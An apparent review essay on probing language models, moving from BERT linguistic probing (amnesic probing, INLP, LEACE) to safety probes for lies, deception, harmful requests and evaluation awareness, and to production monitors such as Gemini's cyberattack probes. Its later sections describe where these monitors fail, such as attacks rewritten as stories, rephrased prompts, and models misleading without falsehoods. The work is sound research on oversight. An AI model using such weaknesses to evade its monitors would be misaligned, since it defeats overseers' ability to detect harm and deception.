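Removing information about broad parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy at predicting hidden words from 57.0% to 33.3%, while removing information at random lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most for function words, from 82% to 17% for determiners and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions. For nouns, it fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT often replaced function words with content words, for example "and" with "rotate". It predicted a noun or verb for 3,982 of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, up from 200 before the removal. This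 pattern is better evidence than the average drop that BERT uses part-of-speech information, because it is what one would expect from a model that has lost that information.

### How both kinds of result can be right

Belinkov contrasts amnesic probing with the agreement experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, in which shifting an LSTM's state along a direction found by a probe improved its choice of verb. Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can identify features the model uses, while Elazar and colleagues concluded from amnesic probing that probes don't always do so. These conclusions are compatible, since one successful case doesn't mean that every decodable property is used.

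The experiments also test different things. Giulianelli and colleagues measured the LSTM's choice of verb, which depends on the subject's number. Elazar and colleagues measured word prediction in general, and removed phrase boundaries just before the output layer, where BERT may already have used them. In their experiment with masked words, removing phrase boundaries from single layers hurt prediction most in layers 5 to 7, although the effect was fairly small.

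In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) found the same difference between layers using one property and one model. In "The skater that the officers love is happy", BERT has to recognise that the verb "is" lies outside the relative clause and agrees with "skater". They used INLP to find eight directions that distinguish words inside relative clauses from words outside them. They then set the signs of a vector's components along these directions to mean "inside" or "outside" and made the components four times as large, rather than deleting them.

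Marking the verb as inside the clause should make BERT more likely to choose the incorrect "are", which agrees with "officers". In the middle layers of BERT-base, this change raised the probability of an error by up to 14 percentage points. Marking the verb as outside the clause lowered the probability by at most 2 points, but it was only 8% before the intervention. In sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, the reduction reached 16 points. Changing random directions produced no such pattern, and the intervention had no significant effect when the two nouns were both singular or both plural. Probes could decode the clause boundary from every layer, but changing it had the expected effect only in the middle layers.

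Ravfogel and colleagues trained the classifiers on sentences in the past tense, where most English verbs don't show number, so the directions were unlikely to encode number itself. They warn that the lack of an effect in other layers is weaker evidence, because BERT's layers are nonlinear and might use the information in a form that linear directions miss.

### Removing too much or too little

The result of an intervention depends on which directions it removes. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that a probe for one property tends to pick up correlated properties too, so removing the probe's directions can damage a model that never used the probed property.

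Suppose that each person's vector has two numbers, and that a classifier predicts profession from the sign of the first. The second number encodes gender, which the classifier ignores. A perfect probe for gender would use the direction (0, 1). If gender and profession are correlated in its training data, the probe may learn (0.6, 0.8) instead. Projecting out this direction has the following effect on two people with the same profession:

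| Person | Original vector | Vector after removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 3) | (−0.8, 0.6) |
| B | (1, −3) | (2.08, −1.56) |

The first number now has a different sign for A and B, so the classifier assigns them different professions. The removal made a fair classifier depend on gender. Its accuracy would also fall, and a researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had used gender before the removal.

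Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use task features even if the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. A probe trained to separate the labels by the widest possible margin will do this if the task features help with the examples closest to the boundary. In one experiment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise contradictions, using examples that either all contained negation words or all lacked them. Removing negation should therefore not have harmed the classifier. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data for INLP, repeated projections eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

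Removing random directions doesn't control for this, because random directions have no special connection with the task. Elazar and colleagues partly controlled for it in another test, by giving BERT the removed labels back and retraining its output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for broad parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so INLP must have removed much else along with the dependency labels. Full recovery doesn't prove that INLP removed only the label, because a label that correlates with the task can make up for other lost information.

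More precise methods of removal can reduce the problem. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the vectors for every label have the same mean. It then derives the smallest change that makes the means equal:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors, and W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction. P keeps only the directions correlated with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For 18 parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, yet a classifier could still beat the majority baseline.

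In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the original tests. They also tried mean projection, which removes one direction for each label, given by the difference between that label's mean vector and the mean of the rest. The table shows BERT's accuracy in predicting visible words, which was 94.1% before any removal.

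| What they removed | Dependency labels | Fine parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property, with INLP | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 |
| As many random directions as INLP | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 |
| Property, with mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 |
| Property, with LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing dependency labels or fine parts of speech, so these two tests provide no evidence that BERT uses either property. With LEACE and mean projection, the matching random removals left accuracy at 93.7% or higher, and removing the property lowered it in every case. BERT therefore seems to use all three properties, but much less than the original figures suggested. For broad parts of speech, accuracy drops by 4 points with LEACE, compared with 32 in the original result.

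Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't repeat the tests for phrase boundaries and named entities, partly because the data were not available. Kumar and colleagues' objection probably doesn't apply to the result for phrase boundaries, since removing too much information would exaggerate the damage, and there was no damage.

Removing too little is a greater risk in the lower layers, because later layers can rebuild a property from the information that remains. When Elazar and colleagues removed broad parts of speech from any one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. *LEACE* therefore also tests removal from every layer in turn. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, this raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random removal did not change it. The other LLaMA and Pythia models showed the same contrast.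 This contrast is strong evidence that these models rely on information linked to parts of speech.

LEACE still can't separate a property from everything correlated with it. It removes any linear feature that helps predict the label, including features the model needs for other reasons, and it leaves nonlinear information in place. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even when the classes have equal means, a linear score can still be informative when judged by how well it ranks examples. It also describes a newer method, SPLINCE, which blocks linear prediction of the property while preserving the covariance between the vectors and the task's labels. This addresses part of Kumar and colleagues' objection, but only when the experimenter has the task's labels.

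### Attention as evidence

Attention weights show how strongly each word draws on every other word. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found individual attention heads that matched particular grammatical relations. In one head, 86.8% of direct objects attended most strongly to their verb. However, BERT-base has 144 heads, so some may match a relation partly by chance, and a large weight doesn't show that the transferred information affects the output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that very different attention weights could often produce nearly the same prediction in recurrent classifiers. Removing or changing heads is a better test of whether a model uses them. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-Russian translation model, and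 its score fell by only 0.15 BLEU points. The heads with recognisable roles tended to be removed last. Belinkov also cites Vig and colleagues (2020), who intervened on heads and neurons and traced gender bias in language models to a small number of components.

### What the surveys concluded

In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass (2019) surveyed work up to early 2019. They found that networks capture a substantial amount of linguistic information, but that probing had become standard practice without a theoretical foundation or enough attention to how the probing task relates to the task the network was trained on. They also called for more work on languages other than English.

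Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) reviewed over 150 studies of BERT in *A Primer in BERTology*. They conclude that BERT has learned a good deal about syntax, meaning and the world, but that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how BERT uses it. They also consider a single test insufficient because different methods can contradict each other. The number of studies is less reassuring than it seems, because many of them probed the same few models with similar classifiers. They would therefore share any mistake in inferring that a model uses the information a probe can decode.

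Belinkov's 2022 review recommends asking how difficult a property is to extract instead of whether it is present, and using interventions to find out what a model does with it. It doesn't expect every study to include every control. Like Ravichander and colleagues, Belinkov still sees a use for ordinary probes when someone plans to build on a model's vectors, because then it matters what the vectors contain, whether or not the original model used it.

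The review also identifies problems that interventions don't solve. Researchers have to choose a property to probe for in advance, and they usually choose one with labelled data, which often exist only in English. Published models also tend to be trained on different data, so it is hard to attribute a difference in probing scores to the architecture. Weller and colleagues' matched pairs of encoders and decoders now allow cleaner comparisons.

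*Holmes* (Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, 2024) drew on a review of over 270 probing studies to build a benchmark of more than 200 datasets, and tested over 50 language models on it. Larger models generally scored higher, but architecture and instruction tuning also affected scores, especially for word structure and syntax. Probes can test a model on grammar without relying on its ability to answer questions about grammar. But their scores measure only what is decodable, and Agarwal and colleagues later found that structural probes' scores barely predicted how well models did on grammatical tests.

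What a probe learns by itself is still a concern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, recommends control tasks and treats low selectivity as a sign that a probe may have exploited spurious features.

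## What carried over to probing large language models for safety

Much recent probing aims to detect something practical, such as whether a large language model is lying, whether a user is asking it for help with something harmful, or whether the model can tell that someone is testing it. Researchers train these probes the same way they train probes for parts of speech, but they need different evidence to show that a probe works as a detector than to show that it explains the model.

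Two of the main worries of the BERT era, that an overly powerful probe may work out part of the answer itself and that the model may not use the information the probe reads, matter less when the probe is used as a detector. A detector has to be right about new cases, and a probe that reliably flags requests for help with cyberattacks does its job either way. Both worries still matter to anyone who concludes from a probe that a model "knows" it is lying, because that is a claim about how the model works.

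Confounded data are a more serious problem in safety probing than in linguistic probing. A part-of-speech probe that relies on word identity gets an inflated score, but a safety detector that relies on the wording of its training examples will miss harmful requests that are phrased differently. Reliable labels are also harder to obtain, because linguists mostly agree on which words are nouns, while researchers have no reference for checking whether a model meant to deceive.

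### Probes for truth

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a probe with three hidden layers on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by memorising facts about one topic. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, using the best layer of each. The same classifier reached only 54% on BERT's vectors, which suggests that the wording alone doesn't reveal whether a statement is true.

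The probe did worse on 245 statements that OPT had generated, which are closer to what a lie detector would have to judge. Accuracy was between 56% and 64%, depending on the layer. The best accuracy rose to 71% after Azaria and Mitchell used some of these statements to choose a stricter threshold for "true".

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters and added negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent. For the last column, the training data also included the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies.

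| Layer (of 60) | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so the scores in the middle column are below chance. A probe that ignored "not" would score roughly 18%, so these probes responded to it somewhat, but far too little. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some property that coincides with truth in the training data, perhaps "true and contains no negation" or "true and commonly believed". Better data can rule out some of these properties but not all, because researchers can only label statements whose truth they already know.

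They also tested contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method by Burns and colleagues (2022) that needs no labels. The probe gives a statement the probability p⁺ and its negation p⁻, and training minimises

L = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss makes the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. A probe for truth would have a low loss, but so would a probe for any other feature that separates the two sentences. On the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. It had learned to detect "not", and its accuracy was 55%.

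Even an accurate truth probe may not reveal what a model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such a probe to someone who predicts stock prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The predictions are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or act on them.

### Labelling deception

A false statement may be an honest mistake, so later studies tried to detect deception itself. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) used linear probes to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers can't yet tell how well such detectors work, because they lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive.

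A simple habit can look like strategic deception. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may only have learned a response to the name. Many studies, including Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues', induce deception with a fictional scenario, and a model that plays a dishonest character may just be following instructions. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, in which case its false answer is arguably honest. Smith and colleagues recommend varying the scenario to see whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes, but this takes far more work than labelling single answers.

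Recent tests support their concern about role-play. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came with the same character prompt, because the probes could not use the prompt to tell the answers apart.

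In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested two probes and two other detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. When a prompt induced the lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models. But both probes did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs and contradict them. A detector that reads the model's written reasoning still reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. The comparison favours this detector, because Cooney had used the written reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

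There may also be no single signal of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. The best universal probe improved AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The larger figure is an upper limit because they chose the probes after seeing the results. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, adds that some models can reliably mislead without saying anything false, so a probe for falsehood would have nothing to detect.

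### Harmful requests and test questions

Harmful requests are easier to label, but they can still differ from the harmless examples in ways unrelated to harm. *False Sense of Security* trained probes to separate harmful requests in one dataset from ordinary prompts in another. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets, but they recognised at most 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a different collection. A classifier that only counted words and short word sequences usually exceeded 95% accuracy on prompts from familiar datasets, so the probes' high scores there were weak evidence that they had detected harm.

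The study then replaced the harmful part of each request and kept its form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. With Llama-3.1-8B, a probe correctly classified only 21% of the altered HarmBench prompts as harmless. When the prompts were reworded, it classified 98% of them correctly. The probe had evidently learned the phrasing of harmful requests in its training data. The vectors may still contain information about harm, because nothing in the training data favored that information over phrasing.

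Probes for test awareness have a similar problem, since test questions often have a fixed format and real users' questions usually don't. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from purpose by rewriting users' prompts as benchmark questions and by using lines from a dialogue benchmark as informal test prompts. The table shows the percentage of each kind of prompt that probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as a test.

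| Prompts | Test? | Probe trained on the first and last rows | Probe trained on all four rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Yes | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Lines from a dialogue benchmark | Yes | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Users' prompts in benchmark format | No | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| Users' prompts | No | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first probe clearly detects format. Devbunova concludes that the second learned to recognise the context, but its test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it may only have learned to recognise those sources. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use.

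Some studies try to avoid such shortcuts from the start. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair have the same task, style and length, and differ only in the wording that indicates a test or real use. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compares its probes with random directions and with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens.

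Here too, a 
probe's success does not show whether the model acts on the information. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that linear probes could distinguish tests from real use in 35 models, usually working best just before the middle layer. Yet adding the corresponding direction to a single layer hardly changed the behaviour of the three models tested this way. The paper interprets this as evidence that interventions need to be stronger and cover several layers, so its main experiments used such interventions.

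### Probes as monitors

Running a probe takes little extra compute because the model has already computed the vectors the probe takes as input. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to flag conversations that could lead to serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples. Particular words made the first examples too easy to classify, so the researchers changed how they generated them and used a word-counting classifier to filter out those that were still too obvious.

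On six datasets from other sources, the probes did about as well as separate language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using roughly a millionth of the computation. But at a threshold that falsely flagged 1% of harmless conversations, the best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones, compared with 55% for the best language model.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes. Among 100,000 conversations, this probe would catch 43 of the 100 high-stakes ones and raise 999 false alarms, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter and having a language model check the uncertain cases.

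*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind probes that Google DeepMind now uses to monitor Gemini for requests related to cyberattacks. The main difficulty was handling long prompts. Training on short prompts took much less compute, but users can submit prompts of up to a million tokens, with the harmful request in only a small part.

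Averaging over tokens hides such a request. Suppose that a probe gives 1,000 harmful tokens a score of 10 and 899,000 harmless ones a score of −1. The average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Kramár and colleagues instead calculate a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and take the highest:

score = max over t of (Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ), with j running from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the probe's score for token j, and αⱼ is a learned weight. The actual probe has ten such sets of scores and weights. The table compares it with other methods, in percent. The overall error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

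| Detector | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Attention probe, weighted average over tokens | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Attention probe, highest window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Probe that adds up 20 single-token maximums | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 | 38.1 |
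| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a classification prompt | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The fourth probe misses no long attacks but raises false alarms on most harmless long prompts, because a few tokens in a million are likely to score high by chance. Using the window probe for most prompts and Gemini 2.5 Flash for the 8% where the probe's output was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, although the margins of error overlap. The window probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

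### Sparse autoencoders and plain probes

Belinkov objected that probing requires researchers to choose a property in advance, which helps explain the interest in sparse autoencoders. These networks learn, without labels, to describe a model's vector with a few active features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept people can recognise.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on sparse autoencoder features. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly with vectors from Gemma-2-9B, and also tried scarce data, unbalanced classes and wrong labels. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, probes on autoencoder features beat the best plain probe in 2.2% of cases. This rose to 19.6% when the autoencoder probes could use all the tokens, but fell to 8.7% when the plain probes could too.

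The autoencoder features did help find a confound. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, a feature that responded to punctuation distinguished the two fairly well, because the AI texts ended in a full stop more often. But a plain probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when applied to a large collection of other text. Kantamneni and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders are useful for other purposes.

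### Which lessons survived

The table compares the advice from the BERT era with current practice.

| Lesson | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compare with baselines, including a text-only classifier | Partly kept | McKenzie and colleagues filtered their data with one, but *False Sense of Security* found that one nearly matched probes for harmful requests |
| Keep the probe simple | Dropped for monitors | Kramár and colleagues chose probes by their errors, and the best ones had hidden layers and attention |
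| Avoid confounded datasets | Partly kept | *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used matched pairs, but von Klinski and colleagues still call for training data that separate truth from related concepts |
| Compare layers | Kept | Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on all 80 layers of their model |
| Test whether the model uses the information | Partly kept | *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* did so, while Kramár and colleagues judged their monitors by detection errors |
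| Choose the property in advance | Kept | Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to define the threat first and then choose a matching probe |

Some of these practices now have a different purpose. In 2019, researchers compared layers to learn how BERT processes a sentence, whereas McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of 80 because it worked best in validation. Having to choose a property in advance used to be considered a limitation of probing, but a company that monitors for cyberattacks already knows what it is looking for. Linear probes remain common in research, even though more complex probes work better as monitors.

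### Did interpretability researchers neglect the earlier work?

Many researchers who study the insides of language models for safety call their field mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that this field bypassed an existing one with similar goals. Chris Olah coined the term in 2020 for work on image models, where it marked a real change from methods that highlight important pixels. When this community turned to language models in 2021, natural language processing researchers had already been studying them with probes, attention and interventions for years.

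According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs and forums until mid-2023, and popular guides to the field often started their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022. In 2023, Belinkov publicly complained that one paper ignored about five years of relevant research, including better baselines. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that newer probes and sparse autoencoders are open to the same criticisms as earlier probes, above all that they lack causal evidence.

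The other side replied that detailed explanations of mechanisms gave deeper insight into models, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe's own account gives this some support. They credit the newcomers with explaining how pairs of attention heads work together to continue a repeated pattern, which went beyond earlier studies of single heads, and say that the newer work on attention more often includes causal tests. The lack of contact was mutual, since many language researchers didn't know that the other community existed.

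The charge of neglecting earlier work seems fair for probing up to about 2023, though it doesn't apply only to mechanistic interpretability. Azaria and Mitchell cite Burns and colleagues' CCS paper but none of the probing studies from 2016 to 2021. More recent papers do acknowledge the earlier work. Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes to Alain and Bengio, and Kantamneni and colleagues cite amnesic probing. Saphra and Wiegreffe noted in 2024 that researchers from both communities were speaking at the same meetings, and that many language researchers had begun to call their work mechanistic.
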